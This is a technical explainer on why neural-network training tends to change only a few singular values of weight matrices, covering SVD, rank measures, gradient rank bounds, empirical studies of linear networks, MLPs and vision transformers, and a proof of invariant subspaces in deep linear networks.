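# Low-rank weight updates: why training changes only a few singular values of a network's weight matrices

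## What does it mean for training to change only a few singular values?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and most of the numbers that training can adjust sit in those layers' weight matrices. When a list of numbers x enters a layer, the layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W and usually applies some simple function to each entry of the result. Training begins from weights W(0) that carry no information about the task. Each step scores the network on some examples with a loss function and computes the gradient G(t), a matrix of the same shape as W whose entries give the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A gradient descent step is then a small move downhill:

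W(t+1) = W(t) − η G(t)

where η is the learning rate. Nearly every weight changes at nearly every step, so a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix ends up with about a million altered weights.

Together, those changes are often much simpler than a million separate numbers would suggest. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (Kwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plots the singular values of the total change, W(t) − W(0), for one weight matrix from each of four networks. These values are the strengths of the change's independent components. In each network, a few grew while the rest stayed small. People describe this by saying that weight updates are low-rank, or that training changes only a few singular values. The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, and neither is precise unless it specifies which matrix is being decomposed and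 what size counts as small.

Most of the plots and proofs concern three kinds of network. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together, computing W_L⋯W₂W₁x. It can represent only what a single matrix can, but each matrix's gradient depends on all the others, so its training is nontrivial yet still simple enough to analyze. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has the same stack of matrices but applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to each entry of the vector passed from one matrix to the next. This lets the network represent nonlinear functions, but most of the exact algebra from the linear case no longer holds. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model treats words. Its layers alternate between attention, which mixes information across patches, and a small MLP that processes each patch separately.

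### Taking a matrix apart

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix A as a sum of simple pieces:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each uᵢvᵢᵀ is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The vᵢ are unit-length input directions at right angles to one another, and the uᵢ are output directions with the same properties. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative and listed in descending order. The term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ takes the part of an input that lies along vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ and points the result along uᵢ. Each matched pair of uᵢ and vᵢ is a singular direction.

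The rank of A is the number of its nonzero singular values, so a single outer product has rank one. A rank-one update can still change every weight in a matrix. For example, a column of 1,000 nonzero numbers times a row of 1,000 nonzero numbers gives a matrix with a million nonzero entries.

The singular values give two measures of A's size. The largest, σ₁, is the most by which A can stretch any input (the spectral norm). The sum of their squares equals the sum of A's squared entries (the square of the Frobenius norm), or "squared size" for short. The decomposition is useful because keeping its first k pieces gives the closest rank-k matrix to A by either measure, and the leftover part has spectral norm σₖ₊₁ (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008, *Sampling from large matrices*).

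### Weights, accumulated updates and gradients

Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* that "low-rank structure" refers to several distinct phenomena in deep learning. For weight matrices, people mostly confuse three spectra, or lists of singular values: those of the weights W(t), the accumulated update W(t) − W(0), and the single-step gradient G(t).

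A small example separates the weights from the update. Let W(0) be 0.1 times the 3 × 3 identity matrix, and suppose training adds 1 in row 1, column 2:

```
         0.1   1     0
W(t)  =  0     0.1   0
         0     0     0.1
```

The accumulated update has one nonzero entry, so its singular values are 1, 0, 0 and its rank is one. The weight matrix has full rank before and after the update, but its singular values change from 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to about 1.010, 0.100, 0.010. (In the upper-left 2 × 2 block, the squares of the two singular values must add up to 1.02, the sum of the squared entries, and their product must equal the determinant, 0.01.) The update doesn't affect the third coordinate, so its singular value stays at exactly 0.1.

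The rank-one update moved two singular values of the weights, one up and one down. Weyl's inequalities explain why only two moved. After a rank-one change, the new i-th singular value must lie between the old (i−1)-th and (i+1)-th. If all the old singular values equal some number ε, then all the new ones except the first and the last must also equal ε. Similarly, a rank-k update to such a matrix moves at most k singular values at the top and k at the bottom. The same factor of two appears in the invariant-subspace theorem for deep linear networks.

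In an ordinary random initialization, the singular values are spread out, so the inequalities allow each of them to change, and a rank-one update will usually change them all slightly. The claim that training changed only a few singular values of the weights is then strictly false, even though the update itself has only one nonzero singular value.

One attraction of scaled orthogonal initialization is that no direction stands out at the start, so any that stand out later must come from training. Each matrix starts as a rotation times ε, so W(0)ᵀW(0) = ε²I, where I is the identity, and all the starting singular values equal ε. If W is not square, only its rows or only its columns can satisfy such a condition, and the matrix is then semi-orthogonal. Balzano and colleagues write ε² in this condition, as do Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth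 Activations*, but Kwon and colleagues write ε, which makes their starting singular values √ε.

An update can also have high rank without changing the singular values of the weights. If training flipped the sign of every weight in the 3 × 3 example, all three singular values would still be 0.1, but the accumulated update would be −0.2 times the identity, which has full rank. Singular values don't capture the directions of the singular vectors, so Balzano and colleagues also plot the angle between each singular vector and its starting position.

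Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a constant factor at each step, gives a less contrived example. If decay reduced the second and third singular values from 0.1 to 0 while training raised the first from 0.1 to 1, the final weights would have rank one, but the update would have singular values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and so rank three. Deep linear networks behave this way in the formula that Balzano and colleagues present. With decay strength λ, the singular values that training otherwise leaves alone shrink roughly as ε(1 − ηλ)ᵗ. The weights therefore approach low rank, while the corresponding singular values of the accumulated update grow toward ε.

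It therefore matters which spectrum a figure shows. Kwon and colleagues plot the singular values of the weight change, W(t) − W(0), whereas Xu and colleagues track those of W(t).

The rank of each gradient doesn't determine the rank of the total update. If three steps each add 1 to a different diagonal entry, each gradient has rank one but the total update has rank three. Full-rank gradients can also add up to a low-rank update. If A has rank one and N has full rank, the successive gradients A + N and A − N will generally both have full rank, but their sum is 2A, which has rank one.

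### How few is few?

Exact rank is a poor guide to any matrix produced by a real computation, and several substitutes exist. In *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) call exact rank ill-posed because a tiny perturbation can change it. Noise and rounding make nearly every singular value nonzero, so a trained matrix tends to have full exact rank whatever its structure.

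The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a stated tolerance τ. Equivalently, as *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) explains, it is the smallest rank of any matrix within spectral distance τ of the original. The numerical rank therefore depends on the choice of τ. MATLAB's default is meant to exclude only singular values that could be due to rounding error. For a 100 × 100 matrix whose largest singular value is 10, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Others set τ to a percentage of the largest singular value, σ₁. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), a tutorial on a different family of networks, calls the threshold essentially arbitrary and recommends reporting it with the results.

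The stable rank avoids a threshold by comparing the squared size with the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed, scales the singular values so that they sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Both measures equal k when a matrix has exactly k nonzero singular values and they are all equal, and both fall as those values become more unequal. Doubling every entry of the matrix changes neither measure, so they can't be used to distinguish a large update from a negligible one.

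Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) set out seven such measures in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*. One is the nuclear rank, which is calculated like the stable rank but without squaring the singular values. Another is the number of directions needed to exceed a chosen share of the squared size. They also prove that stable rank never exceeds nuclear rank, which never exceeds effective rank, which never exceeds exact rank. The gaps between these measures can be very large. The two matrices below have 100 singular values each. One has a single large singular value and 99 equal smaller ones, and in the other, each singular value is half the one before it.

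| Measure | One value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 100 | 100 |
| Numerical rank, tolerance 1% of σ₁ | 100 | 7 |
| Numerical rank, tolerance 20% of σ₁ | 1 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| Nuclear rank | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Effective rank | 88.2 | 4.0 |
| Directions for 90% of squared size | 81 | 2 |

The halving matrix is close to low-rank by every measure except exact rank. Whether the spiked matrix is close to low-rank depends on the measure. Its top direction holds about half of the squared Frobenius norm (100 out of 199). Dropping the other ninety-nine directions gives a spectral error of 1, only a tenth of σ₁, but a Frobenius error of about 71% of the matrix's own Frobenius norm. The stable rank squares the singular values, so the ninety-nine small ones add little to it, while the effective rank counts them almost in full. One paper could report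 "about 2" and another "about 88" for the same accumulated update, and both would be correct. A claim that an update is "approximately low-rank" needs to name the measure and preferably include a plot of the spectrum.

The names also vary between sources. Rudelson and Vershynin introduced the stable rank as the "numerical rank", and Ipsen and Saibaba note that it is also called the "effective rank". But *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* uses "effective rank" for the threshold count. Below, each name refers to the formula given for it above.

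In real networks, the number of components needed also depends on how much of the matrix they must reproduce. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examines the gradient of a language model's loss with respect to its logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token. This gradient is for outputs rather than weights, but its components are counted the same way. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 SVD components reproduce 70% of the gradient. Reproducing 99.9% takes up to 30,000 when the batch holds 500,000 tokens.

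### Why low-rank gradients do not guarantee a low-rank total

There is a tempting short explanation of low-rank updates, which is that gradients are low-rank to begin with. Consider one training example. The layer receives an input x, and backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients from the output backwards, delivers a vector λ containing the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. Raising the weight in row i, column j by a small amount raises output i by that amount times xⱼ, so the slope for that weight is λᵢxⱼ. Those slopes together form the outer product λxᵀ, which has rank at most one. For a batch of B examples, the gradient is the average of B such matrices:

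G = (1/B)(λ₁x₁ᵀ + λ₂x₂ᵀ + … + λ_B x_Bᵀ)

The gradient of a weight matrix over a batch of B examples has rank at most B, as Gurung and Campbell (2026) explain in *Bi-Phase Training*. In a language model, every token passes through the matrix separately, so the rank is limited by the number of tokens instead, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens*. If a batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, the gradient therefore can't have full rank. *DAGER* (2024), a method for reconstructing a model's input text from its gradients, relies on this.

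This bound on rank is a strong restriction for a single prompt, but it often has no effect in ordinary training. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) trained language models with hidden layers 512 to 2,048 numbers wide on batches of 122,000 to 786,000 tokens. For those batches, the bound is hundreds of times larger than the layer width, so it doesn't limit the rank of the update.

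Deep linear networks offer a better bound, which depends on the label dimension K, the number of network outputs (usually the number of classes). Suppose also that the data are whitened, meaning that someone has transformed the inputs so that their features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. If X holds the inputs as columns and Y the desired outputs, whitening means XXᵀ = I. Under squared-error loss, training then amounts to making the product of the weight matrices match a fixed target matrix Φ = YXᵀ, and the gradient for any one layer is

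G = Pᵀ(W_L⋯W₁ − Φ)Qᵀ

where P is the product of the layers above and Q the product of the layers below. The matrix in the middle has only K rows, so G has rank at most K. With ten classes, that is rank ten at every step, however many images are in the batch.

This still doesn't guarantee that the total change is low-rank, because P and Q change during training and the ten directions can change with them. The rank of a sum can be as large as the sum of the ranks. With one example per step, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix could accumulate a full-rank change in 1,000 steps, each of rank one. Lialin and colleagues used this fact to build a training method that learns a low-rank update, merges it into the weights and starts another, so the total change can have a higher rank than any single update. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a line of work based on the same principle.

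A low-rank update can raise the smoother measures by more than it can raise exact rank. Ipsen and Saibaba show that the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the stable ranks. For example, if the spiked matrix from the table has its singular values arranged along the diagonal, subtracting 9 from the entry of 10 is a rank-one step that leaves the identity matrix. The stable rank jumps from about 2 to 100 and the effective rank rises from about 88 to 100, although the step itself has a stable rank and an effective rank of only 1. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a sum is at most the sum of the effective ranks for positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric ones with no negative eigenvalues), and left the general case open. The step in this example is not positive semidefinite, and the rule fails.

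The optimizer can also raise the rank within a single step. Adam, the standard choice for training transformers, divides each entry of an averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. At the first step, this replaces nearly every entry with plus or minus the same amount. For example, a square gradient matrix whose entry in row i, column j is i − j + ½ has rank two at any size above 1 × 1. Its matrix of signs, which has +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, has full rank.

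For the accumulated update to stay low-rank over thousands of steps, the steps must keep reusing the same few directions, or whatever they add outside those directions must stay small or cancel. The outer-product formula doesn't guarantee either. Gurung and Campbell tracked the rank of W(t) − W(0) in the second layer of a three-layer MLP trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. After one step of plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches), the rank followed the batch-size bound. After one step of Adam, it was already high. By the end of training, it was close to full under both optimizers at every batch size. With batches of 16, plain stochastic gradient descent reached nearly full rank within a few steps.

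This result can be consistent with the plots of Kwon and colleagues, which include an MLP. A rank count includes every singular value above its tolerance, however small, whereas the plots show the relative sizes of the singular values. The halving matrix in the table has an exact rank of 100 and a stable rank of 1.33, and an accumulated update with a similar spectrum would fit both reports.

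## What was observed in linear networks, MLPs and vision transformers?

Kwon and colleagues tracked the penultimate weight matrix, the one just before the matrix that produces the class scores, in four image classifiers. Their plots show a few singular values of the accumulated update growing while the rest stayed small. Balzano and colleagues reprint the figure in their survey, adding a second view on a logarithmic axis and naming the loss functions.

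The two simpler networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the two larger ones on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image, and ViT-B is the "base"-sized vision transformer.

| Network | Data | Loss | Optimizer | Learning rate | Batch size | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
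| Deep linear network | MNIST | Squared error | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.01 | 128 | Orthogonal |
| MLP | MNIST | Cross-entropy | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.01 | 128 | Random uniform |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05, falling along a cosine curve | 128 | Random uniform |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Adam | 10⁻⁵, falling along a cosine curve | 512 | Random uniform |

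(Cross-entropy penalizes a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next.)

Only the linear network combined an orthogonal start with squared error, as the theory of deep linear networks assumes, so the other three plots suggest a more general pattern. But their setups differ in too many ways to show which choices make an update more or less low-rank. Kwon and colleagues also don't name the MLP's activation function, which would be useful to know because Xu and colleagues found the pattern clearer with smooth activations than with ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

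Neither paper counts the singular values that grew or sets a threshold for growth. The closest figure is the 40 directions, four for each class, that Kwon and colleagues chose to keep when they later compressed linear layers in an MLP and a small ViT.

### Did the directions stay the same?

An update can have a few large singular values at every step without the same directions being involved throughout. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured how far the ten leading singular directions of the weight matrix turned between consecutive steps:

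distance = 10 − ‖U(t)ᵀU(t+1)‖²

Here the columns of U(t) are the ten leading singular vectors of W(t), and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm. The distance is 0 if the two sets of vectors span the same space and 10 if the two spaces are at right angles. The distance stayed very small in all four networks, which Kwon and colleagues took as a hint that training happens within an invariant subspace.

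This is weak evidence, because small turns can add up. If all ten directions turned by 0.1° per step, the distance between consecutive steps would be only about 0.00003, but after 900 steps every direction could be at right angles to where it began. The ViT's learning rate was also very low, which makes consecutive steps look alike whatever happens in the long run. Comparing each step with the first or last one would be a better test.

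### What the plots can hide

Large singular values dominate a plot even when the small ones matter together. For example, the second matrix of the last MLP block in ViT-B has 768 rows and 3,072 columns. (Kwon and colleagues treat the corresponding matrix in their small ViT as the penultimate one.) If training changed every entry by 0.001 in a rank-one pattern, that change would have a single nonzero singular value, about 1.54. If training also moved every entry up or down by 0.001 at random, that second change would have 768 nonzero singular values, roughly between 0.03 and 0.08. The sum of squared entries is the same for both changes, but a plot of their combined singular values on an ordinary axis would show one large value and the rest close to zero.

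The survey's logarithmic axis shows how high such a floor is, but the reader still has to square several hundred values and add them up. The near-full rank that Gurung and Campbell counted also came from a penultimate matrix.

Weight decay makes the VGG-16 plot harder to interpret, because the accumulated update includes the shrinkage of the initial weights. In the usual implementation, momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of weight decay by ten. At the starting learning rate, the initial weights would then halve about every 2,800 steps, or seven passes through CIFAR-10, in any direction unaffected by the loss gradient. The small singular values of the accumulated update should therefore grow toward those of W(0). If they look flat in the plot, it is because the leading values are much larger.

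The choice of matrix matters as well. Each plot covers one matrix, while the twelve blocks of ViT-B contain 72, and the penultimate matrix is where a low-rank update is easiest to explain. Let V be the last matrix, with ten rows, one for each class. If no activation came between the two matrices, backpropagation would deliver to the penultimate one the vector

λ = Vᵀδ

where δ holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the ten class scores. Every λ would be a combination of V's ten rows. If V also stayed fixed, all the gradients would share those ten output directions. Plain gradient descent could then never build an accumulated update of rank above ten, however varied the images and however long the training.

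This limit is looser in real networks because V changes during training and an activation function rescales the entries of λ differently for each example. But a ten-class dataset still pushes the penultimate matrix toward a low-rank update, so the four plots can't show whether low-rank updates are a general tendency of training or an effect of having only ten outputs. A dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, would be a harder test because the same argument would allow 1,000 directions. The ViT-B matrix has only 768 rows, so the argument would not limit the rank of its update.

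The figure's caption attributes the pattern to gradient descent, but the ViT used Adam, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step. That makes the ViT plot more interesting, because the argument from ten output directions doesn't apply to Adam's steps. Xu and colleagues also found that Adam, momentum and a newer optimizer called Muon all train MLPs mostly within the same small subspaces as gradient descent. The training details don't include the ViT's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much it had learned from a random start at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

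### Deep and shallow layers of a vision transformer

For one of the four architectures, the ViT, Balzano and colleagues looked beyond the penultimate matrix. They trained a ViT with the same settings and plotted the singular values of two kinds of matrix at several depths. One is the value matrix, which produces the content that attention passes between patches. The other is described as a "projection" matrix in the caption and as an MLP layer in the text. Both kinds looked low-rank in the deeper layers, but not clearly so in the shallower ones.

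The captions don't specify whether these are singular values of the weights or of the accumulated update. If they belong to the update, the shallow layers changed in many directions, and the penultimate matrix was a favorable case for finding a low-rank update. That would also differ from deep linear networks with whitened data, where the gradient's rank is at most K in every layer.

If the singular values are those of the weights, the shallow layers may have moved less during training. A random uniform matrix starts with a broad spectrum, and a small low-rank update leaves most of it intact. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. With 98 batches in a pass through CIFAR-10, each weight moves by at most about 0.001 per pass, so the initial weights could dominate the spectrum for a long time.

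Elsewhere, the survey cites the four-network figure as evidence that deeper layers have simpler structure. But the figure shows only one layer of each network, so the evidence for this claim comes from the layer-by-layer plots and from earlier work that the survey cites.

### Measurements across whole networks

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, took a wider sample. They followed the weight matrices throughout four networks and averaged the results over three random seeds:

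- VGG-16, which classified CIFAR-10 images
- a UNet, a convolutional network that here generated images of MNIST digits
- an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time, for speech recognition
- a transformer language model

The experiments used settings close to those in earlier work. VGG-16, for example, was trained for 164 passes through the data, with three tenfold cuts in the learning rate. Each convolutional layer's four-dimensional weight array was flattened into a matrix with one row per output channel.

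In all four networks, the largest singular values grew disproportionately. Effective rank fell in nearly every matrix, though the amount varied by layer. VGG-16 showed a sharp change midway through training, which Yunis and colleagues attributed to a cut in the learning rate.

These results support a general tendency toward unequal singular values, and they don't depend on the choice of a single layer. But they concern the weights W(t), not the accumulated update, and none of the four networks is a vision transformer. Effective rank can also fall without becoming low. To test how much the smaller singular values mattered, Yunis and colleagues removed the smallest half from every matrix except the final layer. The networks performed nearly as well as before, and much better than when the largest half was removed. But for a matrix with 512 singular values, the largest half still contains 256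 directions, far more than the handful in the four-network figure.

Their measure is also hard to compare between layers. The formula they print takes the entropy of the scaled singular values, without the exponential, and divides it by the rank of the matrix. A matrix with 64 equal singular values scores 0.065 and one with 512 equal singular values scores 0.012, although both are as far from low-rank as they can be. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the blocks in their VGG-16 plot come from differences in the number of channels, which would fit the formula's dependence on matrix size. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of the same matrix over time.

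When Yunis and colleagues increased weight decay, the effective rank of the weight matrices fell further, and at excessive settings the weights collapsed toward zero. Weight decay can have the opposite effect on the accumulated update, as in the deep linear example above.

Training does not always produce low-rank weights. In one of their smaller experiments, Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. When trained on 30% of the possible sums with strong weight decay, the model first memorized the training sums and only much later began to get unseen ones right, a delay known as grokking. Its weights became low-rank just as its accuracy on unseen sums improved. Without weight decay, neither the improvement nor the low-rank weights appeared within the training budget. With 90% of the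 sums as training data, the weights became low-rank even without weight decay, so the amount of data can matter as much as the optimizer's settings.

Yunis and colleagues also looked beyond consecutive steps, comparing the first 100 singular directions of each matrix during training with those at the end. The leading directions settled into their final positions earlier than the others, so they did turn during training.

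That doesn't rule out an update with fixed directions. Suppose training adds a growing multiple of one fixed outer product to a random matrix. The leading singular direction of the weights starts out random and turns toward that of the outer product as the multiple grows, even though the update never changes direction. Settling the question would require tracking the singular directions of W(t) − W(0), but both groups tracked those of W(t).

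Many analyses of deep linear networks assume that the output directions of each matrix line up with the input directions of the next. Yunis and colleagues found no such alignment at the start of training in the four larger networks, and only weak alignment among the leading directions later. They conclude that the mechanism that lowers the rank may differ from the one in linear theory.

Some papers describe trained weights that divide less sharply into a few active directions and a mostly inactive remainder. In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) try to explain a "bulk+tail" spectrum, in which most singular values form a continuous mass and a tail of larger ones extends beyond it. They report that their theory agrees with experiments on MLPs and transformers. According to *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, modern training methods tend to produce heavy-tailed weight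 spectra, in which the large values thin out gradually.

When singular values decline gradually, there is no clear cutoff between large and small ones. If the i-th of 100 singular values is 1/√i, the stable rank is about 5, but it takes 60 directions to capture 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. These spectra are of the weights, so they don't contradict the plots of Kwon and colleagues.

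### Low-rank features

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) studied the features a network computes. They took the last hidden layer's outputs for a set of inputs and recorded the similarity of every pair in a table called a Gram matrix. After training, deeper networks had Gram matrices of lower effective rank, both in linear networks and with each of six activation functions. In linear networks, this also held across several optimizers, including random search, which uses no gradients.

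Huh and colleagues found the same trend with depth before training, when they drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks of up to 16 layers. Low-rank updates therefore can't be its cause. Training shifted the effective rank toward that of the target function, but networks of different depths ended at different values even when all of them fitted the training data perfectly.

Low-rank features don't require low-rank weights either. A matrix with singular values 1 and ½ has an effective rank of 1.89. Multiplying eight such matrices with their singular directions aligned gives a product with singular values 1 and 1/256, and an effective rank of only 1.03. The depth effect of Huh and colleagues could therefore appear in a network whose accumulated updates all have high rank. Balzano and colleagues cite a study of transformers that found stronger low-rank structure in the activations than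 in the weights.

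## Why does a deep linear network leave most singular directions unchanged?

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* that if a deep linear network has d × d weight matrices and its target matrix Φ has rank r, gradient descent leaves at least d − 2r singular directions of every weight matrix exactly unchanged. With d = 1,000 and r = 3, at least 994 of the 1,000 directions stay fixed, even though training changes nearly all of the matrix's million entries.

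Low-rank gradients alone couldn't guarantee this, since their directions can change from step to step. The proof closes that gap by finding directions that no step ever turns. It needs four assumptions:

- Φ has rank r, and 2r is less than d.
- The inputs are whitened, or are simply the identity matrix, and the loss is squared error. Training then minimizes ½‖W_L⋯W₁ − Φ‖².
- Each weight matrix starts as a rotation times ε.
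- Every layer learns by gradient descent on the full dataset, with or without weight decay.

Under these assumptions, each layer l has two rotations, U_l and V_l, that depend only on Φ and the starting weights. At every step t, the layer's weight matrix has the form

```
              [ M_l(t)     0     ]
W_l(t) = U_l  [                  ]  V_lᵀ
              [   0     ρ(t) I   ]
```

All the learning happens in M_l(t), a 2r × 2r matrix. The first 2r columns of V_l and U_l span the active subspace on the input and output sides, respectively. The other d − 2r columns span the invariant subspace, where W_l only multiplies each input direction by ρ(t) and sends it to its matching output direction. The singular value ρ(t) is the same for all invariant directions and starts at ε. The zeros mean that no signal crosses between the two subspaces. Each layer's output directions are also the next layer's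 input directions (U_l = V_{l+1}), so a signal in the invariant subspace stays there through every layer of the network.

### One step with two layers

Two layers are enough to show how the proof works. The gradient for the first layer is

G₁ = W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁ − Φ) = W₂ᵀW₂W₁ − W₂ᵀΦ

At the start, W₂ᵀW₂ = ε²I, so the gradient is a multiple of W₁ minus a matrix A = W₂ᵀΦ, whose rank is at most r because Φ has rank r. The first step is therefore

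W₁(1) = (1 − ηε²)W₁(0) + ηA

(Weight decay would only subtract ηλ from the number in brackets. Balzano and colleagues present the same argument, but their printed update omits η from the ε² term and from A.)

The factor in front of W₁(0) shrinks all the singular values equally and turns nothing. Only A can turn a singular direction, so the task is to find directions that A doesn't touch. Take a unit-length input direction v, and let u be the direction to which the starting weights send it, so that W₁(0)v = εu. Because W₁(0) is a rotation times ε, it is also true that W₁(0)ᵀu = εv, which makes u and v a matched pair. Now suppose that A annihilates the pair from both sides:

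Av = 0 and Aᵀu = 0

Then the step gives

W₁(1)v = ε(1 − ηε²)u and W₁(1)ᵀu = ε(1 − ηε²)v

So u and v are still a matched pair of singular vectors after the step, with a slightly smaller singular value.

Many directions v satisfy both Av = 0 and Aᵀu = 0. The first condition imposes at most r independent linear equations on the d coordinates of v. Since u = W₁(0)v/ε, the second adds at most r more. The solutions therefore form a subspace of at least d − 2r dimensions.

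The argument relies on the orthogonal start. When all the singular values of a matrix are equal, any input direction can serve as a singular direction, so we can choose the ones that A annihilates. An ordinary random matrix has unequal singular values, which fix its singular directions independently of Φ, and there is no reason to expect A to annihilate any of them.

The same directions pass through to the second layer, whose gradient at the start is

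G₂ = (W₂W₁ − Φ)W₁ᵀ = ε²W₂ − ΦW₁ᵀ

This is again a multiple of the weights minus a matrix of rank at most r. We now follow the input direction u and define the output direction z by W₂(0)u = εz. The new low-rank term, ΦW₁ᵀ, must map u to zero, and its transpose must map z to zero. The first condition holds because ΦW₁ᵀu = εΦv, and Φv = 0 since Av = W₂ᵀΦv = 0 and W₂ is invertible. The second holds because Φᵀz = ΦᵀW₂u/ε = Aᵀu/ε = 0. The second layer adds no new conditions, so the number of invariant directions doesn't fall as the network gets deeper.

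### Why 2r and not r?

The conditions on A boil down to two conditions on the target:

Φv = 0 and Φᵀz = 0

The first means that the correct output for v is zero. The second means that the correct output for any input has no component along z, the direction in which the untrained network sends v. A rank-r target responds to r input directions and produces outputs in r output directions. The starting weights don't depend on Φ, so the r input directions the target responds to are generally different from the r that the untrained network sends into the target's output directions. Both sets have to change, for a total of 2r directions.

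The two sets coincide if both weight matrices start at ε times the identity and Φ is symmetric. Then z = v, the two conditions become one, and only r directions change. Usually the sets differ, as in the 3 × 3 example in the first section. There, a change in row 1, column 2 involves one coordinate as input and another as output, so it leaves only the third unchanged.

The number 2r also follows from Weyl's inequalities. *The limit empirical spectral distribution of Gaussian monic complex matrix polynomials* (Barbarino and Noferini, 2020) states them for changes of any rank. As in the first section, a rank-k change to a matrix with equal singular values raises at most k of them and lowers at most k. The first training step adds ηA, which has rank at most r, to a matrix whose singular values all equal ε(1 − ηε²), so at least d − 2r of them must keep that value.

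This argument covers singular values but not directions, and its guarantee weakens with every step. If each step added an unrelated rank-3 matrix to a 30 × 30 scaled rotation, the argument would guarantee that 24 singular values stay equal after the first step, then 18, 12, 6 and finally 0 after the fifth. The theorem is much stronger because it identifies 24 directions that stay fixed at every step.

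### Every later step

After one step, W₂ is generally no longer a scaled rotation, so W₂ᵀW₂ is not a multiple of the identity. The gradient then no longer splits into a multiple of W₁ and a rank-r term. The full proof avoids this problem by following only the invariant directions.

Suppose that at step t the two layers satisfy

W₁v = ρu, W₁ᵀu = ρv, W₂u = ρz, W₂ᵀz = ρu

These equations hold at the start, with ρ = ε. The conditions Φv = 0 and Φᵀz = 0 hold throughout training, because Φ, v and z never change. Applying the first layer's gradient to v gives

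G₁v = W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁v − Φv) = W₂ᵀ(ρ²z) = ρ³u

In the other direction,

G₁ᵀu = (W₂W₁ − Φ)ᵀW₂u = ρ(W₁ᵀW₂ᵀz − Φᵀz) = ρ³v

So the gradient maps v to a multiple of u, and its transpose maps u to the same multiple of v. After the step, W₁v = (ρ − ηρ³)u and W₁ᵀu = (ρ − ηρ³)v. The same calculation for the second layer gives G₂u = ρ³z and G₂ᵀz = ρ³u. All four equations therefore hold at step t + 1, with ρ − ηρ³ in place of ρ. Since they hold at the start, they hold at every step.

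The equations also explain the zeros in the theorem's matrix. Because W₁v = ρu, an invariant input v produces no output in the active directions. Because W₁ᵀu = ρv, an input orthogonal to every invariant v produces no output along any invariant u.

With L layers, the proof follows v through a longer chain of directions, and each matrix in the chain contributes a factor of ρ. The gradient term for any one layer contains 2L − 1 such factors, so ρ³ becomes ρ²ᴸ⁻¹.

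The algebra holds for any learning rate, so the invariant directions would stay fixed even if the rate were so high that training diverged. The theorem restricts where the weights can move but does not guarantee that they reach a good solution.

### How far the shared singular value moves

The directions are fixed, but their singular value is not. With weight decay of strength λ, it follows the rule

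ρ(t+1) = ρ(t) × (1 − ηλ − ηρ(t)²ᴸ⁻²)

The last term arises because the network initially maps the input v to an output of size ρᴸ along z, when the correct output is zero. Gradient descent reduces this error by shrinking ρ in every layer.

How quickly this happens depends very strongly on ε. In a three-layer network, the last term is ηρ⁴. It starts at η when ε = 1 but at only 0.0001η when ε = 0.1. For small learning rates and no weight decay, the rule is close to a differential equation with the solution

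ρ(t) ≈ [ε^(−n) + nηt]^(−1/n), with n = 2L − 2

The table gives ρ after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Layers | Starting from ε = 0.1 | Starting from ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0913 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.0999 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.1000 | 0.577 |

With three layers, the shared singular value shrinks by about 0.1% if it starts at 0.1, and by about 60% if it starts at 1. The singular values are therefore almost unchanged only when ε is small, but the directions are equally fixed in both cases.

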